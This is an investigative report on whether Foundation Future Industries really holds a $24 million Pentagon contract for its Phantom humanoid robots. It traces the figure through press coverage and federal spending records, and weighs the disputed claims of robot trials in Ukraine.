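# The $24 million Pentagon contract reported for Foundation Future Industries' Phantom humanoid robots

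## The company and how the Pentagon pays for robot research

Foundation Future Industries is a San Francisco company that builds humanoid robots, which have two legs, two arms and hands so that they can work in places and with tools made for people. On 3 April 2026 the news site Semafor reported that the company had signed a $24 million deal with the Pentagon, the US Department of Defense (also styled the Department of War since September 2025), and had begun testing its robots in Ukraine. Later that month Fox Business, in *Eric Trump-backed robot startup lands $24M Pentagon deal to compete with China*, described a $24 million contract to test the company's Phantom robot. In November both the contract and the tests in Ukraine came into dispute. Focal News, in *SoMa Robotics Startup Pivots from Factories to Battlefields* (2026), reported that federal spending records show no such award to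 Foundation, and that a journalist who accompanied the team bound for Ukraine said the team never crossed the border.

### The founders and the turn to defence

Sankaet Pathak, Arjun Sethi and Mike LeBlanc started the company in April 2024, originally as Foundation Robotics Labs. Pathak, the chief executive, had spent the previous decade running a financial technology firm, Synapse. *From combat to space* (Oitzman, 2025) reports that LeBlanc had been a major in the US Marine Corps and then co-founded Cobalt Robotics, a maker of security robots, for which he raised $120 million. The third founder, Sethi, runs the venture capital firm Tribe Capital. Tribe was the main investor when Pathak announced in August 2024 that Foundation had raised $11 million, American Banker reported in *Former Synapse CEO raises $11 million for his new robotics startup*. The company missed a payroll in October 2026,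 Wilkins (2026) reported in *Eric Trump’s Robot Soldier Startup Fails to Pay Employees*.

The Next Web's article *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president's son*, written after the Fox Business interview, put Foundation's total funding at roughly $21 million. By that figure, the reported $24 million contract was worth more than everything investors had put into the company.

Foundation originally planned to build robots for civilian work. A fundraising document from the spring of 2024 promised robots "to take over work that humans do in factories, warehouses and eventually homes". Factories would also supply recordings of physical work to train the robots' software on, which is what a young robot company lacks most. Pathak told Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, that a robot maker has to gather such data as it goes, and that gathering nearly all of it would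 probably take a decade.

Focal News dates the change of direction to 2025. By March of that year, only weeks after Phantom's first public showing, as a DJ in a San Francisco nightclub, the company was promising humanoid robots for warfare on its website, as Schwartz and Garfinkle (2025) noted in *The spectacular Synapse collapse*. A former employee told Focal News that the move into weapons surprised some of the staff and that at least two people quit over it. Before the end of the year, NewsNation's *AI-powered soldiers* described Foundation as seeking Defense Department contracts and breaking with larger robotics firms that had pledged not to arm their machines. Pathak defended the break in Assembly Magazine's *Start-up Aims to Make Humanoid Robots for Military* (2025), saying that refusing to weaponise robots "sounds virtuous on face value, but it really isn't". The company still leased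 out Phantom for manufacturing and warehouse work, its first market.

### Synapse and the missing customer money

Pathak's previous company, Synapse, filed for bankruptcy on 22 April 2024, the same month Foundation began. He had co-founded Synapse as a student in 2014. Many apps that offer savings accounts have no banking licence, so Synapse connected them to licensed banks that held their customers' money, and it kept the records of which bank held each customer's money. In September 2023 Synapse lost both its most important bank, Evolve Bank & Trust of Arkansas, and its largest client, the business-banking startup Mercury, which moved more than $3 billion of deposits out of Synapse to work with Evolve directly.

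In May customers lost access to more than $200 million of their money, and the bankruptcy court took control away from Synapse's management, citing "gross" mismanagement. The judge appointed as trustee Jelena McWilliams, a former head of the federal agency that insures bank deposits. She estimated that the banks held between $65 million and $95 million less than customers' recorded balances. Schwartz and Garfinkle describe a woman who had put $280,000 from the sale of her house into one of the apps and learned that she would get back $500.

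Pathak blames Evolve Bank & Trust. He says the bank took fees from customer funds, including some it had no right to, and transferred nearly $50 million too much when Mercury left. Mercury replied that it had investigated the claim and found no evidence for it. Evolve blames Synapse's bookkeeping. In *Update on Ledger Reconciliation and Release of End User Funds* (2024), Evolve said that the consulting firm Ankura had checked Synapse's ledgers against Synapse's own transaction data and the Federal Reserve's, and that the ledgers contradicted both. In one example, a ledger showed one group of customers' balance at Evolve rising by about $85 million in a single day, while the bank had taken in $2.7 million.

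That is strong evidence that the ledgers were wrong, but it does not show where the money went. Evolve hired Ankura, which could not work out where the funds beyond Evolve had gone because the other banks in the network did not take part. Pathak has some support on the size of the gap. Mikula (2025), in *CFPB Allocates $46 Million To Synapse/Evolve Victims In First-Ever Fintech Bailout*, pointed out that Finra, the brokerage industry's own regulator, put the discrepancy at a bank that appears to be Evolve at about $92 million, which matches Pathak's figure. The match does not show who made the error, and Pathak has conceded faults on Synapse's side. According to PYMNTS, in *Is Former Synapse CEO Already Moving on With a Robotics Startup?*, he wrote in a 2023 letter to Evolve that Synapse might have "incorrectly received" $3.25 million from customer accounts, and he told creditors in June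 2024 that Synapse might have mixed customers' money with its own operating funds.

The CFPB, the federal regulator for consumer finance, alleged that Synapse had failed to keep adequate records of where customers' money was and to make sure those records matched the banks' own, according to the bureau's case summary, *Synapse Financial Technologies, Inc*. The case ended in September 2025 without a trial, in an agreed judgment with a $1 penalty. The penalty allowed the bureau to draw on a fund for victims, and it has set aside $46,248,291 for them. Federal prosecutors in New York had meanwhile opened a criminal investigation into Synapse; Pathak said in early 2025 that they had not contacted him. Customers' suits against the banks were still ongoing in May 2026, according to Law360's docket for *Margul et al v. Evolve Bank & Trust et al*.

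The man who vouches for Foundation's figures last ran a company whose own figures nobody could reconcile. That history does not bear directly on a robot contract, and its central dispute remains open. He told Schwartz and Garfinkle that he had "come full circle" to the view that he had run the company the right way, and that the lesson of its collapse was that people fail and machines should do more of the work.

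### The General Motors claims

A smaller episode is more relevant to the $24 million because it concerns what Foundation told outsiders about a large customer. In June 2024, a CNBC report also carried by NECN described a pitch sent to an email group of about 1,500 startup executives and investors when Foundation was seeking the last $1 million of its $11 million. According to the pitch, General Motors had committed to invest and would be the first customer, with a "targeted" purchase order of $300 million. GM had also, according to the pitch, opened its factories so Foundation could collect training data, and a team was supposedly at its plant in Mexico that week.

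GM's spokesman said the carmaker had never had an agreement of any kind with Foundation and that any claim to the contrary was "fabricated". GM had only met the company's executives a few times. LeBlanc confirmed GM's account to CNBC and said he was embarrassed that such marketing material existed. Pathak did not respond.

This was one document from a two-month-old company, and startups commonly oversell themselves to investors. But someone had presented a few meetings as an investment, an order and a data agreement. The Next Web later exaggerated the claim further, reporting that GM had already placed an order that the pitch had described only as a target. Both exaggerations are good reasons to look for a signed record behind any later figure.

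### How research money reaches a small firm

Small companies often enter military research through the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme, which Congress created in 1982. Federal agencies that spend $100 million or more a year on outside research must reserve 3.2% of that money for the programme, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026). Eleven agencies take part, including the Pentagon.

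The programme has three phases. In Phase I, an agency pays a firm to find out whether an idea could work, usually over six months to a year and for less than $300,000. Phase II pays for a prototype, commonly over about two years and for up to about $2 million. A firm that can already show its idea is feasible may go straight to Phase II. *The Air Force Bought a Dispatcher, Not a Humanoid* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) reports that Asylon, which runs inspection drones and robot dogs, did this. On 1 December 2026, the Air Force awarded it $1,999,698 for an 18-month project to add a humanoid to a fleet of robots that one person can supervise.

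A Phase III award covers work that derives from earlier SBIR research. The agency pays for it out of other funds and may choose the firm without a new competition. The programme sets no upper limit on Phase III awards, so a sum like $24 million is quite possible there, though it would be far too large for Phase I or II. A Phase III award is a contract for a particular piece of work and does not give the firm general approval to sell robots to the armed forces. The Next Web misread the term when it wrote that a Phase III designation qualifies Foundation as "an approved military vendor".

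The programme's legal authority expired on 30 September 2025. The Small Business Administration, which oversees the programme, announced in *Administrator Loeffler Applauds SBIR-STTR Reauthorization* (2026) that President Trump had signed a renewal on 13 April 2026, extending it until 30 September 2031. Agencies stopped issuing new awards during the lapse, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *SBIR/STTR Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026). Semafor reported a "recently inked" deal ten days before the signing, so the deal is very unlikely to be a new Phase I or Phase II award. The report could refer to an older contract or to one outside SBIR. A Phase III award is harder to rule out, because its money comes from outside the programme.

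The renewal law created "strategic breakthrough awards" close in size to the reported $24 million, but they did not yet exist when Semafor published its report. The larger agencies can give up to $30 million to a firm that has held at least one Phase II award, provided the firm matches the sum dollar for dollar with new private capital or government money from outside the programme.

### One project, several dollar figures

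The organisation that signs with the government is the prime contractor, and federal spending records list the award under its name. It may pay other firms, called subcontractors, to do part of the work. In the Air Force project, Asylon is the prime contractor and Agility Robotics supplies the hardware, including its humanoid robot Digit. A search of prime awards for Agility's name would therefore miss this one.

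Each contract also has an obligated amount, which is the money the government has legally committed so far, and a ceiling, which is the most the contract could pay if the agency exercised every option and Congress kept providing the funds. The two can differ widely for years, and an agency that loses interest may never spend the rest.

Suppose a university signs a five-year Navy contract, worth up to $10 million, to develop a robot that fights fires aboard ships. The Navy has so far committed $3 million, and the university pays a small company $400,000 to build the robot's hands. The university can announce a $10 million contract, the spending records will show $3 million, and the small company's accounts will show $400,000. All three are accurate figures for the same robot. The company can fairly say that it works on a $10 million Navy project, but not that it won a $10 million Navy contract,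 because the university holds that contract.

Takeovers add to the confusion over company names. If a buyer acquires a contractor's shares, the contractor normally becomes a subsidiary and keeps its contracts under its old name. If the buyer takes only the assets, the government has to agree to accept it as the new party to the contract, which lawyers call novation. In both cases the buyer gets the remaining work and payments. Money that the old firm earned and spent before the sale is not the buyer's income, though it still counts towards the contract's total. A buyer that takes over the earlier SBIR research as the contractor's successor can also become eligible for Phase III awards that build on it.

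Foundation acquired Boardwalk Robotics, a smaller robotics firm that holds four federal contracts worth a total of $3.22 million by Focal News' count. A search of the spending records for Foundation's name alone would miss those contracts, so an empty result would not prove that the company has no military work.

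## What the company and the press said about the contract

The $24 million figure was in print at least three weeks before Semafor reported a newly signed deal. In March 2026, TIME's *MARCH OF THE MACHINES* reported that Foundation already had research contracts with the Army, Navy and Air Force worth "a combined $24 million", including an SBIR Phase III award. Levytska (2026) summarised the article for the news site Ukrainska Pravda on 13 March in *Two humanoid soldier robots delivered to Ukraine by US company*. Over the following six months, other news organisations described the same sum as one contract, then as several, then as one again.

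### The first totals

By late February 2026 Foundation had at least $18 million in contracts with the Army, Navy and Air Force, according to eWeek's *San Francisco Startup Pitches Armed Humanoid Robots to Trump Administration* (2026), which relayed a story by the local television station NBC Bay Area. The station based its figure on federal contracting data. De Boer's undated article, *SF Startup Pitches Trump on Militarizing Humanoid Robots*, gives a third total, $10 million, without a source.

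The reported total rose from $18 million to $24 million in about two weeks, but Foundation may not have won anything new in that time. The earlier figure, from NBC Bay Area, was only a minimum. Totals for the same contracts can also differ depending on whether they count obligated amounts or ceilings, and whether they include a partner's contracts. eWeek lists no contract numbers and does not say whether the contracts were in Foundation's name or another organisation's.

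### One new deal

On 3 April Semafor wrote that Foundation had "recently inked a $24 million deal with the Pentagon". It gave no source for the figure. TIME had described several existing contracts with three services, rather than one new deal with the whole department.

Semafor was almost certainly describing the contracts that TIME had already reported. A separate contract worth the same amount would have brought Foundation's military contracts to about $48 million by April, yet in late May CNBC still put the company's total at $24 million. If these were the same contracts, that would also explain how a small firm could seem to sign a research deal while the SBIR programme had lapsed.

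The claim reached a much larger audience on 23 April, when Maria Bartiromo interviewed Pathak and Eric Trump on the Fox Business programme *Mornings with Maria*. Trump, the president's son, is an investor in Foundation and its chief strategy adviser. According to Focal News, Bartiromo said the company had "just secured a $24 million contract with the Pentagon". Fox Business's article about the interview also described a single, recent contract.

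Trump mostly praised the robots. He said they fist-bump and high-five people and follow commands, and that their uses were "unlimited", from industry and the military to hospitality. He said he had invested because the United States had to beat China. Fox Business paraphrased Pathak as saying that the country was competitive in air warfare and that the contract was meant to strengthen it on land. In the passages that Fox Business and Common Dreams (2026) published, neither man corrected Bartiromo's description.

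### Several contracts again

Around early May, The Next Web again referred to "research contracts" in the plural. It said Foundation had inherited some of them by buying Boardwalk Robotics, including an Air Force SBIR award of about $1.8 million. That award accounts for less than a tenth of the $24 million.

At the end of the month, CNBC reported that Foundation had already received research contracts "totaling $24 million", according to Ukrinform's *US start-up plans to send new humanoid military robots to Ukraine*. In June, Corbyn's BBC article *Could humanoid robots be heading for the battlefield?* also described research contracts worth $24 million.

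In July WIRED asked Foundation for more information. The company gave details of two contracts inherited from Boardwalk and three that came through the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), a Florida nonprofit that had worked closely with Boardwalk. WIRED called Bartiromo's claim "a bit fuzzy" and concluded that Foundation did not appear to have secured any new government money on its own.

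This is the most useful answer the company is known to have given reporters about the money. A company with a $24 million contract in its own name would have had good reason to mention it when a reporter asked. The answer also fits badly with the word "just", because Foundation bought Boardwalk a few months after its own founding in 2024, and any contract that came with the purchase was more than a year old by the time of the Fox Business interview. WIRED does not say who held the other three. If IHMC did, Foundation or Boardwalk was probably a subcontractor.

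In August, *Killer robots are on the horizon* (Duncan, 2026), published in The Washington Post, reported that the company "says it holds a $24 million contract with the Pentagon". Foundation was apparently still claiming a single contract a month after it had described five to WIRED. In September, *These Robot Soldiers Are Getting Downright Terrifying* (Tangermann, 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that Foundation had "recently signed" the contract, although Semafor had called the deal recent more than five months earlier.

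### What the money was supposed to buy

The accounts also differ on what the military was paying for, and few of them give details that a reader could check.

| Account | Purpose of the money | Details that could help to identify a contract |
|---|---|---|
| eWeek, relaying NBC Bay Area, February | Research, logistics and equipment manufacturing | Three services; federal contracting data |
| TIME, March | Research | Three services; an SBIR Phase III award |
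| Semafor, April | Not stated | None |
| Fox Business, April | Testing heavy-duty humanoid robots | None |
| The Next Web, about early May | Research, including tests of robots for breaching enemy positions | Three services; an Air Force award of about $1.8 million |
| Ukrinform, relaying CNBC, May | Feasibility tests in inspection, logistics and weapons handling | Three services |
| Corbyn, June | Piloting the technology with the US military | None |
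| WIRED, July | Not stated | Two contracts from Boardwalk and three through IHMC |
| Tangermann, September | Developing robot soldiers | None |

CNBC gives the most specific description, that of a feasibility test, which is far more limited than a contract to develop robot soldiers. Such a test is meant to find out whether a robot could do a job at all, and paying for one does not commit the military to buying any robots. Pathak told Corbyn that the American pilot program covered only handling weapons, not firing them.

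The work that came through IHMC may have been even further from combat. Corbyn describes the institute's military-funded humanoid projects as focused on non-combat uses. If the three contracts belong to those projects, most of the contracts Foundation described to WIRED were not for fighting robots.

The claim that the contract covers breaching (forcing a way into a defended building or position) seems to come from a separate plan for tests with the Marine Corps. In March, TIME reported that Foundation had its research contracts and was "also due to begin tests with the Marine Corps". Levytska explained that in those tests the robots would learn to place explosives on doors so that troops could enter more safely. Fox Business then described the robots in the contract as "designed to breach enemy sites". By May, The Next Web reported that the $24 million included agreements to test robots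 in breaching scenarios. The Marine Corps is part of the Department of the Navy, so a Navy contract could conceivably pay for such tests, but The Next Web did not identify one.

Semafor reported in one sentence that Foundation had signed a deal and had begun tests in Ukraine of robots that could inspect and transport weapons. Three weeks later, Common Dreams wrote that the contract "will see its robots deployed in Ukraine" to inspect and transport weapons. Semafor had not said that the Pentagon deal paid for any work in Ukraine.

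### How the figure spread

Later outlets often repeated the figure from earlier coverage but described the contract differently. The radio station WIBC closely rewrote the Fox Business article but changed a contract to "test" Phantom into a deal to "develop" it. A social media post that Common Dreams reproduced attributed the contract to Eric Trump himself, calling it "his $24 million Pentagon contract for robots".

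TIME misread the term "SBIR Phase III" when it wrote that the award effectively made Foundation "an approved military vendor". About two months later, The Next Web made the same error and used the same phrase. Two reporters reading the contracts separately would be unlikely to do that, so The Next Web probably took this part of its account from TIME or from someone repeating it. The Ugandan magazine The Independent (2026) reprinted TIME's article with the error.

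The claim also appears in a database that many readers would trust, run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, to collect news about harm and possible harm from AI. The entry *Pentagon Awards $24M Contract for AI-Enabled Humanoid Military Robots* states the award as fact. Its summary is labelled "AI generated", and a notice on the page warns against treating the information as the official view of the OECD or its members. The entry shows that news organisations had reported a contract, but not that anyone at the OECD had checked whether it existed.

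Such repetition adds very little to the evidence. Two reports support each other when their reporters found the same thing independently, for example when one reads the contract and another hears about it from the office that signed it. If ten outlets copy a wrong total from an eleventh, all eleven are wrong. CNBC and the BBC did speak to Pathak themselves, so they may not have copied TIME. But if Pathak gave each of them the figure, they were still relying on his word alone.

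The exact agreement on $24 million suggests a common source, because people who add up research contracts separately tend to get different totals. NBC Bay Area checked the contracting data and got a different figure. Both NBC Bay Area and WIRED, which questioned the company, found several contracts rather than the single award that Bartiromo announced.

### No statement from the Pentagon

The Pentagon could settle much of this by naming the contract or contracts, but it appears to have made no public statement about them. It did not respond to The Washington Post's request for comment for Duncan's article, which was about autonomous weapons in general. Its silence is not a denial, and the Post may not have asked about Foundation.

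*Foundation Robotics Conflict-Zone Positioning*, published by the specialist site Robotics Press, pointed out that the $24 million was reported with no named programme office or contract type. It said military research investment could mean anything from a $250,000 SBIR Phase I award to a major "other transaction" agreement, which the Pentagon can sign outside its normal purchasing rules.

The military sometimes publishes such details for small firms. The U.S. Army's *Advanced drone weaponization tech soars with Army innovation funding* describes an award of more than $9 million to Orbital Research. It names the Pentagon office that made the award in September 2022, the programme that supplied the money and the SBIR Phase III authority behind the purchase. It also lists the 1,700 gliding munitions and 24 drones that the company bought for soldiers to assess. Neither the Pentagon nor Foundation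 appears to have published anything comparable for the $24 million.

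## What federal spending records show

In November 2026 Focal News reported that federal records show no $24 million contract awarded to Foundation, and that IHMC, a Florida research institute that works with Foundation's subsidiary Boardwalk Robotics, had won an award of about that size a year earlier. IHMC's Pentagon contract is for a humanoid robot and is worth up to $24.8 million. Boardwalk's four contracts total $3.22 million, about 13% of the sum that Fox Business reported.

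### Boardwalk's four contracts

Boardwalk was based in Pensacola, Florida, where IHMC is also based. Buying Boardwalk gave the young Foundation a history of government-funded research that it could not have built alone. Focal News gives only a total for the four contracts, but public databases of small-business research awards describe two Boardwalk projects that may be among them.

In October 2020 the Army gave Boardwalk a $111,359 SBIR Phase I award to design SupplyBot, a humanoid robot that would carry supplies to soldiers in places ordinary ground vehicles cannot reach. Inknowvation's *SupplyBot* (2022) describes a robot that would follow narrow trails, climb rocky hills, stairs and ladders, open doors and crawl through windows. The project ended in October 2021. Inknowvation lists no Phase II award to build a prototype, but it last edited the entry in September 2022, so any later award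 would be missing.

NASA paid for the other project, which ran from July 2023 to February 2024. According to *Handler* (2023), the award's entry on the SBIR programme's website, Boardwalk received $156,499 to develop software that helps a robot pick things up. The software would recognise nearby objects, build a digital copy of the scene and work out where the robot's hand should grip. Because NASA is not part of the Pentagon, Boardwalk's military total is at most about $3.06 million if this is one of the four contracts.

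Both projects finished before Foundation existed, so neither could have brought it any new income.

The largest Boardwalk award in the press coverage is about $1.8 million from the Air Force's SBIR program. The Next Web doesn't give its date, phase or purpose. The amount would suit a Phase II project, but it could also be a Phase III award.

If the Army, NASA and Air Force awards are three of the four Boardwalk contracts that Focal News counted, the fourth is worth about $1.15 million. Foundation had described only two contracts to WIRED in July, perhaps leaving out the two small projects that had ended before the purchase. The other two would be worth about $2.95 million together.

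### IHMC's Navy contract

The Office of Naval Research, which funds research for the Navy and Marine Corps, signed the much larger contract with IHMC on 21 August 2025. HigherGov (2025), a service that republishes federal contract data, lists its title as "Squadbot V3: High Performance Humanoid for Urban Outdoor Operations". The "V3" suggests that earlier versions exist. The entry does not mention Phantom or weapons.

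IHMC won the contract through an open call for research proposals, for which HigherGov records 99 bids. The Navy covers the institute's costs but pays it no profit. The contract is almost certainly not the SBIR Phase III award that TIME included in its total. SBIR is a programme for small businesses, but the contract data class IHMC, a nonprofit, as a large organisation, and the Navy did not reserve the contract for small firms.

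| Contract holder | Agency | Start | Amount | Type | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boardwalk | Army | October 2020 | $111,359 | SBIR Phase I | Humanoid to resupply soldiers in rough terrain | Inknowvation |
| Boardwalk | NASA | July 2023 | $156,499 | SBIR Phase I | Software for recognising and gripping objects | *Handler* |
| Boardwalk | Air Force | Not reported | About $1.8 million | SBIR, phase not reported | Not reported | The Next Web |
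| IHMC | Navy | August 2025 | $1.26 million obligated; ceiling of $24.8 million | Research contract outside SBIR | Humanoid for outdoor work in cities | HigherGov |

The Navy had legally committed $1,255,777 to IHMC's contract, about 5% of its $24,817,299 ceiling. That amount was unchanged when the Navy last updated the record in December 2025. The contract was due to end on 20 August 2026, and HigherGov lists no later potential end date. Unless the Navy has since extended the contract and added money, most of the ceiling will have gone unused.

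Such a gap is common and does not mean that the Navy was unhappy with the robot. For example, the Air Force awarded Firestorm Labs, a San Diego company that supplies small drones, an SBIR Phase III contract worth $100 million but obligated $5,000 at the time of award, according to a contract notice reproduced by EnvZone. The notice lists the specific aircraft, services and research projects that the Air Force may buy, and does not make Firestorm a generally approved vendor.

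Neither Foundation nor Boardwalk appears as a subcontractor on the Squadbot contract. HigherGov lists no subcontracts about three months into the work, and the federal record still showed none after the December update. The contract includes a subcontracting plan, in which a large contractor sets goals for giving work to smaller firms. IHMC may well have intended to hire Boardwalk, but the plan does not show that it did.

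### Accounting for the other $20.8 million

Subtracting Boardwalk's $3.22 million from the reported $24 million leaves $20.78 million unexplained. That figure depends heavily on whether one counts the Squadbot contract and, if so, whether one uses its obligated amount or its ceiling.

| What is counted | Total | Share of $24 million |
|---|---|---|
| Boardwalk's four contracts | $3.22 million | 13% |
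| Boardwalk's contracts and the money obligated for Squadbot | $4.48 million | 19% |
| The Squadbot ceiling alone | $24.82 million | 103% |
| Boardwalk's contracts and the Squadbot ceiling | $28.04 million | 117% |

Subcontracts probably account for some of the difference, because Foundation told WIRED that three of its contracts came through IHMC, but they could not account for much of it if the money came from Squadbot. If IHMC had passed on to Boardwalk every dollar the Navy obligated for Squadbot, the company's total would still have been below $4.5 million. IHMC's other contracts would then have had to supply about $19.5 million more to reach $24 million. Even if the Navy had paid the full Squadbot ceiling, IHMC would have had to give Boardwalk 84% of it, which is hard to believe because IHMC won the contract to do the research.

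Another possibility is that Boardwalk's contracts have high ceilings. Focal News does not say whether its $3.22 million counts obligated amounts or ceilings, and a Phase III contract like Firestorm's can have a ceiling thousands of times larger than its first payment. One Boardwalk contract with a ceiling of about $21 million would make the reported total correct. But federal records list the ceiling next to the obligated amount, so anyone who looked up the four contracts should have noticed a ceiling that high. Foundation would also have had good reason to mention such a contract to WIRED.

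The most likely explanation is that someone counted IHMC's contract as Foundation's own. The Pentagon is paying for Squadbot, a humanoid robot, under a contract held by IHMC, a close partner of Foundation's subsidiary. The contract's $24.8 million ceiling is also close to the reported $24 million. It would round to $25 million, but people often drop the decimals when they quote a large sum.

TIME's account doesn't fit this explanation well, because it described a combined total from the Army, Navy and Air Force that included an SBIR Phase III award, while Squadbot is a single Navy contract outside SBIR. Adding Boardwalk's contracts to the Squadbot ceiling brings the total to $28 million, more than the reported $24 million. TIME may have combined a figure for one contract with a description of several, or the $24 million may be the sum of other contracts that nobody has listed publicly. Foundation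 does not appear to have said that its figure refers to Squadbot.

Wilkins instead writes that Foundation has a $24 million contract that reportedly came with its 2024 purchase of Boardwalk. That cannot be the Squadbot contract, which the Navy signed with IHMC in August 2025, after the purchase. The purchase gave Foundation a relationship with IHMC, but Foundation did not buy the institute or acquire its contracts.

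A classified contract would not appear in public records, but there is little reason to suspect one here. Companies generally cannot publicise the value and purpose of classified work, and Fox Business reported both after an interview with Foundation's chief executive. NBC Bay Area's earlier total also came from public data.

### NBC Bay Area's $18 million

The station's figure of at least $18 million is harder to explain than the $24 million. eWeek repeated it in February 2026, six months after the Navy signed the Squadbot contract, so that contract was probably already in the public data.

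Boardwalk's four contracts would leave about $14.8 million of the station's total unexplained. Adding the money obligated for Squadbot would reduce that only to about $13.5 million, while counting Squadbot at its ceiling would take the total well past $18 million. The words "at least" would still be accurate, but a reporter who had found a $24.8 million contract would be unlikely to have described the total that way.

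NBC Bay Area may have counted other IHMC contracts, perhaps for earlier versions of Squadbot, and left out the newest one. Or it may have included only part of the Squadbot ceiling. Without the station's list of contracts, it is impossible to tell which explanation is right. But most of the $18 million cannot have come from the contracts Focal News found in Boardwalk's name, and Focal News found no $24 million award in Foundation's name. The station probably included money the military had awarded to someone else.

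This weakens what had looked like independent support for Foundation's claim. The $18 million was the only published total with a stated basis in federal data, and a company with that much in military contracts in February might easily have reached $24 million by April. If the station was counting a partner's contracts, its figure is weak evidence of how much the Pentagon had agreed to pay Foundation.

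### What the databases can miss

Public databases of federal spending have gaps, some of which could hide a real contract. Pentagon contracts usually appear about 90 days after signing, a delay meant to protect information about military operations. But Semafor reported the $24 million deal on 3 April, so a contract signed by then should have been public by early July, more than four months before Focal News published its finding on 14 November.

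On 7 April 2026 the Navy placed an SBIR Phase III order with another company for just under $27 million. Its public record shows how a contract of this size normally appears in the data. The record gives the date, identifies the order as Phase III and lists the whole amount as obligated. The order cannot be the missing contract because it falls under an agreement from the 2022 fiscal year, before Foundation existed. It also shows that the military could still place Phase III orders while the SBIR programme had lapsed.

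Agencies can also delete records. The General Services Administration, which runs the government's contract database, explains in its *Contract Awards API* that users can retrieve contracts deleted within the previous six months, but only by requesting them specifically. An ordinary search in November could therefore have missed a contract that an agency entered in the spring and later deleted. There is no evidence that this happened, and an agency would have little reason to delete the record of a contract still in force.

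A search for Foundation's present name might also miss an award under its original one, Foundation Robotics Labs. Each organisation in federal records has a unique identifier, which helps prevent this problem. Boardwalk and IHMC have different identifiers, and the Squadbot contract lists IHMC's. A repeat search for Foundation would be more reliable if it used the company's identifier as well as both names.

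Subcontracts are the least reliable part of the data because prime contractors must report them themselves, and many reports arrive late or not at all. The absence of subcontracts from the Squadbot record is weak evidence that IHMC hired no subcontractors. Foundation's statement to WIRED gives some reason to think that Boardwalk did receive work from IHMC. No amount was reported, so Boardwalk's share could be anything from nothing to a substantial part of the $1.26 million that the Navy had obligated.

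The Pentagon's "other transaction" agreements could hide a larger sum. The Pentagon often makes these agreements through a consortium, a group of companies and research organisations with one manager. Public records may then list the manager instead of the company that does the work. This is probably the most plausible way a search could miss a large agreement with Foundation. But no report of the $24 million describes such an agreement, and the five contracts that Foundation listed for WIRED all came from Boardwalk or through IHMC.

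### How Foundation accounts for the difference

Foundation does not appear to have published a breakdown of the $24 million. The list it gave WIRED is the closest thing to one and agrees well with the spending records.

But the company has apparently claimed a single contract too. *This startup wants to build an army of humanoid robot soldiers*, an article that also appears as an anonymous repost, cites a Foundation spokesperson who reportedly said the startup had secured a $24 million Pentagon contract. An anonymous copy is weak evidence, but The Washington Post also attributed the claim to the company in August. So the mistake, if it was one, was probably not just a television presenter's careless wording.

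Pathak gave a different impression that same month in an interview with Fox News Digital. According to a repost of the article, *Humanoid robots pitched to DHS for southern border surveillance* (2026), he said that Foundation was talking to the Air Force, Navy, Army and Department of Homeland Security. "We're starting to negotiate contracts," he said. He could have meant additional contracts, but the wording is odd if the Pentagon had already signed a $24 million deal with his company months earlier.

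The Department of Homeland Security told Fox News Digital that it had no pilots or active prime contracts with Foundation. That department is separate from the Pentagon, so its statement does not settle the dispute over the $24 million. Foundation could settle most of it by giving a contract number, which anyone could use to look up who holds the contract, how much the military has obligated and what the work is. If Foundation's share comes through IHMC, the subcontract would show how much the company was due to receive.

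## Whether the robots were tested in Ukraine

Foundation says two Phantom MK-1 robots, its first humanoid model, went to Ukraine in February 2026 for trials in supply runs and reconnaissance. The company called this the first known deployment of humanoid robots in a combat theatre, according to The Next Web's *A startup with Eric Trump as adviser is testing humanoid robots*, which relayed a late-May CNBC interview with Pathak. By November, a journalist who had travelled with the team was disputing that the trip reached Ukraine.

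### What TIME's reporter saw

Much of the coverage goes back to Charlie Campbell's TIME article of 9 March 2026, also available in The Independent (Uganda) as *Rise of the AI soldiers* (2026). Campbell visited Foundation's San Francisco headquarters in late February, where a Phantom held a revolver, a pistol, a shotgun and a replica rifle, and a robot collapsed more than once. The article also mentions tests of Phantom in factories and dockyards from Atlanta to Singapore, but does not describe one at work in Ukraine.

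Campbell wrote that two Phantoms "were sent to Ukraine—initially for frontline-reconnaissance support". The sentence has no named source and does not report that the robots arrived or did anything there. Campbell later refers to what LeBlanc discovered "upon taking Phantom to Ukraine", which implies an arrival, but the phrase is Campbell's and not a quotation from LeBlanc.

LeBlanc's quoted remarks are about the war. He called it "a complete robot war", with people in support, and described troops in dug-in positions who risked a drone attack whenever they went outside. A former Marine could have learned all of this on a visit without a robot. Campbell also wrote that Foundation "wants to get Phantoms onto the front line", so in March deploying them there was still a goal.

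Other outlets soon reported more than TIME had. Levytska wrote that Foundation had "handed over" the robots to Ukraine. Ukrinform wrote in *Ukraine receives humanoid robots for testing in combat conditions* that they "were delivered" and that the Pentagon was preparing them for combat, although TIME had written that Foundation was doing the preparing. Wilkins's headline, *Company Testing Humanoid Robot Soldiers on Frontlines of Ukraine*, placed them on the front line. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, was more careful and attributed the claim of delivery to what the company had told TIME. All three Ukrainian reports relied on TIME, so they are not local confirmation of the delivery.

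### Pathak's changing account

Pathak gave his fullest account to Business Insider in April, in *This startup wants to build an army of humanoid robot soldiers*. The article describes a "closed pilot demonstration" at an undisclosed location. Pathak said it tested only "supply pickup", in which a robot carries supplies in from outside so that a soldier does not risk being shot. He also said he did not want to "overstate" the pilot.

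He said "You can hear bombs go off" and described most places outside Kyiv as a battlefield. By that standard, a warehouse hundreds of kilometres from the fighting would count as a combat theatre. He gave no date, load or distance, and did not name the people who watched.

Over the spring, the accounts came to differ on what the robots were doing and whether the tests had finished.

| Account | Task in Ukraine | Stage |
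|---|---|---|
| TIME, March | Reconnaissance support at the front | Robots sent |
| Semafor, early April | Not stated | Tests begun |
| Business Insider, April | Supply pickup only | One demonstration, completed |
| The Next Web, relaying CNBC in May | Logistics in hazardous areas | Tests completed |
| Corbyn, June | Tests by the Ukrainian military, with weaponisation included | Still under way |

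Most of these accounts could fit together if Foundation planned reconnaissance, demonstrated only a supply run, and then left the robots with the Ukrainian military for weapons trials. But in late May CNBC described logistics tests that had already finished, with an improved model to follow later in the year. Within about two weeks, Corbyn reported that tests were under way and included weapons. The MK-1 that Corbyn saw in San Francisco had no battery, so the units in Ukraine would have needed a power cable unless they were different.

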